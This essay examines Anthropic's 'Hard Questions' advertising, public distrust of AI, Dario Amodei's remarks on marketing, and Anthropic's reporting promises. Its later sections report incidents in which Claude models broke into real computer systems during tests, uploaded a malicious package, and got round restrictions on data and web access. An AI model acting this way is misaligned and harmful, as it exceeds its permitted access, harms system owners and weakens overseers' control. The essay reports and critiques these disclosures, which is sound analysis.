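Beer didn't believe any film could have solved Anthropic's problem, because he thought the anger wasn't about the film. In his article for Fast Company Middle East, he cited a report that employers gave AI as the reason for 43 percent of American job cuts in May. He also cited the investor Mark Cuban, who had written in June that anger about data centres isn't only about data centres.

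Beer also thought that any script would have risked trivialising serious problems if it was too much fun, or looking insincere if it was too serious.

The dilemma Beer describes is real, but it applies to fewer ads than he suggests. He recalls that Anthropic's funny February films about chatbots with sales pitches helped make Claude look like the good guy. Those films could be funny because they were about advertising, which few people worry much about. The first "Keep thinking" film was neither solemn nor silly, and much of the press liked it, though it said little about the dangers of AI. The dilemma is hardest to escape when a company wants to discuss mass unemployment and human extinction in a commercial for its own product.

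Beer thinks AI companies can win trust through what they do. He treats everything a company does as a statement about its brand, and he liked Cuban's proposal that the heads of the large AI companies tour the towns that stand to lose jobs. Cuban wanted them to help those towns rather than explain the benefits of AI, which he thought it was too late to do. Beer added that such a tour might make a great ad.

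That last remark weakens the contrast between conduct and advertising. People can't give a company credit for conduct they have never heard of, and most won't read its technical reports, so somebody has to tell them. Beer wrote that advertising *alone* couldn't fix the problem, so it could still be useful once there is something to report. He offers no evidence that conduct would restore trust, and some of the angriest people might see the tour as a publicity stunt, though a town that received help would still benefit.

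### What Amodei wrote about glitzy marketing

Dario Amodei made a similar point in a statement on X on 15 August, five weeks after the film came out. Willison (2026) quoted the passage about trust the next day. Amodei agreed that the public's negative view of AI was a big problem. He blamed "a crisis of trust" whose causes go back decades, in which ordinary people always suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of finding some new way to cheat them.

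He didn't think that "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" would win that trust back. Some people had urged Anthropic to run one, he wrote, but telling the public that AI will cure cancer had become a cliché that most people found deceptive. He argued that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

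In *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Ma (2026) reported that Amodei concluded Anthropic should avoid empty promises and talk honestly about the risks until there were real achievements. He thought this would be no worse for public trust than ignoring the risks, and might be better. Ma also noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, and that Amodei had recently softened his well-known warning about white-collar jobs.

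None of this strictly contradicts the "Hard Questions" ad. Amodei rejected marketing with a positive spin, which hardly describes a film that opens with a burning house and moves on to a graveyard. The film's first half follows his recommendation not to avoid the fears.

The second half is more awkward for him. One of the film's voices hopes that AI will cure things nobody is close to understanding, which is a vaguer version of the cancer cliché. The film was also glossy and ran during a World Cup quarter-final, so it could fairly be called "glitzy". Anthropic had been running a big campaign for almost a year, but the passage doesn't mention the film, and a reader who knew nothing else would suppose that the company had been advised to run such a campaign and had declined.

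Amodei could reply that the ad had other purposes. It invited people to send in questions, and it may have attracted customers, who can prefer Claude to ChatGPT without trusting either company much. That would make the post and the film consistent, but he would have to concede that the film was never likely to do much for public trust. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, accused AI executives of believing they could overcome mistrust with "a little razzle-dazzle". The accusation doesn't fit what Amodei wrote in August, though it fits the film his company broadcast in July rather better.

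His explanation of the mistrust is also incomplete. When Pew first asked Americans in 2021 whether AI made them more concerned or more excited, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. By June 2026, according to Roser, the ratio was more than five to one. Pew had changed its wording slightly, and concern about a technology isn't the same as distrust of the companies that make it. Still, suspicion that goes back decades can't by itself explain such a change in under five years. It may have made people readier to think the worst, but something about AI or the AI companies must have given them new reasons to do so.

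Curing cancer might not be enough to win public trust either. It would show that AI can do great good, and nearly half of the Public Record's respondents named curing diseases as a leading hope. But it wouldn't reassure someone who expects to lose a job, or show that a company would stop if its next model proved dangerous. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, the same respondents most often chose making AI companies legally liable for harm (47 percent) and putting safety before growth (44 percent), both of which limit what the companies can do.

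### The promise to track and report

At the end of its announcement of the film, Anthropic said that in return for people's hardest questions, it would "publicly track and report the specific actions we're taking" to address them. It would also be clear about "the ways in which we might fall short of our stated goals".

The wording gives Anthropic a lot of discretion, with no deadline and no explanation of how it will choose among the questions. Anthropic could satisfy the part about how it *might* fall short with a general warning that things may go wrong, even if it never admitted that anything had.

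To convince a sceptic, Anthropic would have to do more than the advertisement's wording requires. It would have to publish the questions it received, including the hostile ones, and say which it did not intend to act on. For each of the others, it would have to name an action, a date, and a measure of success, then report the result by that measure after the date, whether good or bad. Setting the measure in advance would prevent the company from later choosing one that happened to have improved.

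The company has published something close to this for some of its safety work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal from February to develop an internal method for finding ways to trick Claude into helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such tricks. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027, explained how it would make the comparison, and said it was only moderately confident of succeeding. In October it announced that it had met the goal early.

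Anyone can follow that entry from the promise to the result, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal. Anthropic also set the goal months before the Hard Questions initiative began, so the goal can't be a response to the public's questions. It does concern one of the fears in the July announcement, that AI's capabilities will fall into the wrong hands.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, covers many more topics. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei promises "an honest accounting" and says she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. The report assesses Anthropic against five goals, including that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved" and that everyone shares in the benefits of AI. It closes with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to oversee its public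 mission.

The foreword begins with successes. Claude helped the World Health Organization's Africa office produce its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day, and helped security workers find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. These are specific actions, as promised, but they are Claude's, and much of what people asked in the film was about what Anthropic will do. The report's main sections follow the company's goals, so a person who sent in a question would have to work out which section answers it. The second edition will be a better test, because readers can see whether Anthropic keeps the same measures and what it says about any that have got worse.

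Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also bears directly on the question about brakes. It proposed that AI developers publish how much of their research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the AI agents involved, and how the developers divide up their computing power, and it gave Anthropic's own figures for all three. Nobody can sensibly decide when to slow AI development without knowing how fast it is moving, so this is a useful partial answer, and more than the film offered.

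### The break-ins as a test

On 30 July, three weeks after the film appeared, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. By 9 September the number had risen to four. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

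Anthropic admitted further, less serious behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and found ways round restrictions on data and on its own web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the known cases had caused minimal harm.

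These disclosures are the best evidence that Anthropic meant what it promised about falling short. They concern actual failures and embarrass the company, and Anthropic made them while it was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic did not present them as answers to the film's hard questions, but they amount to a qualified no to the first one, whether AI can be trusted.

There is still reason for caution, because the owners of the systems that Claude entered might have discovered and publicised the break-ins themselves, and a company that expects to be found out does better to speak first. In October, Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations and many details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses that others could exploit. Those are good reasons, but outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic's word that the harm was small. For the July incidents, Anthropic said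 it planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The disclosures should also give readers more reason to believe what Anthropic reports about its own models, but less reason to believe that it has those models under control. A poll that asked only whether people trusted the company would combine these two kinds of trust. It might well record a fall, and executives elsewhere could conclude that it is better not to disclose such problems. A company that reports no break-ins may have had none or may not have looked for them.

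How much honesty should count depends on what people need from the company. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best available option and still be inadequate. He thought Anthropic's safety culture was relatively strong but not strong enough. Someone choosing between chatbots may need to know only that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors. But for someone worried about human survival, as most of Quinnipiac's respondents were to some degree, being more careful than OpenAI may be far from enough.

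Outside inspection could help with both kinds of trust. Anthropic says it plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations to verify its safety practices and report incidents, with about as much access as its internal risk teams have. This fits public opinion, since 86 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The Public Record's respondents also trusted independent experts almost three times as often as AI companies. The evaluators will deserve that trust only if they can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes and Anthropic can't dismiss them for it.
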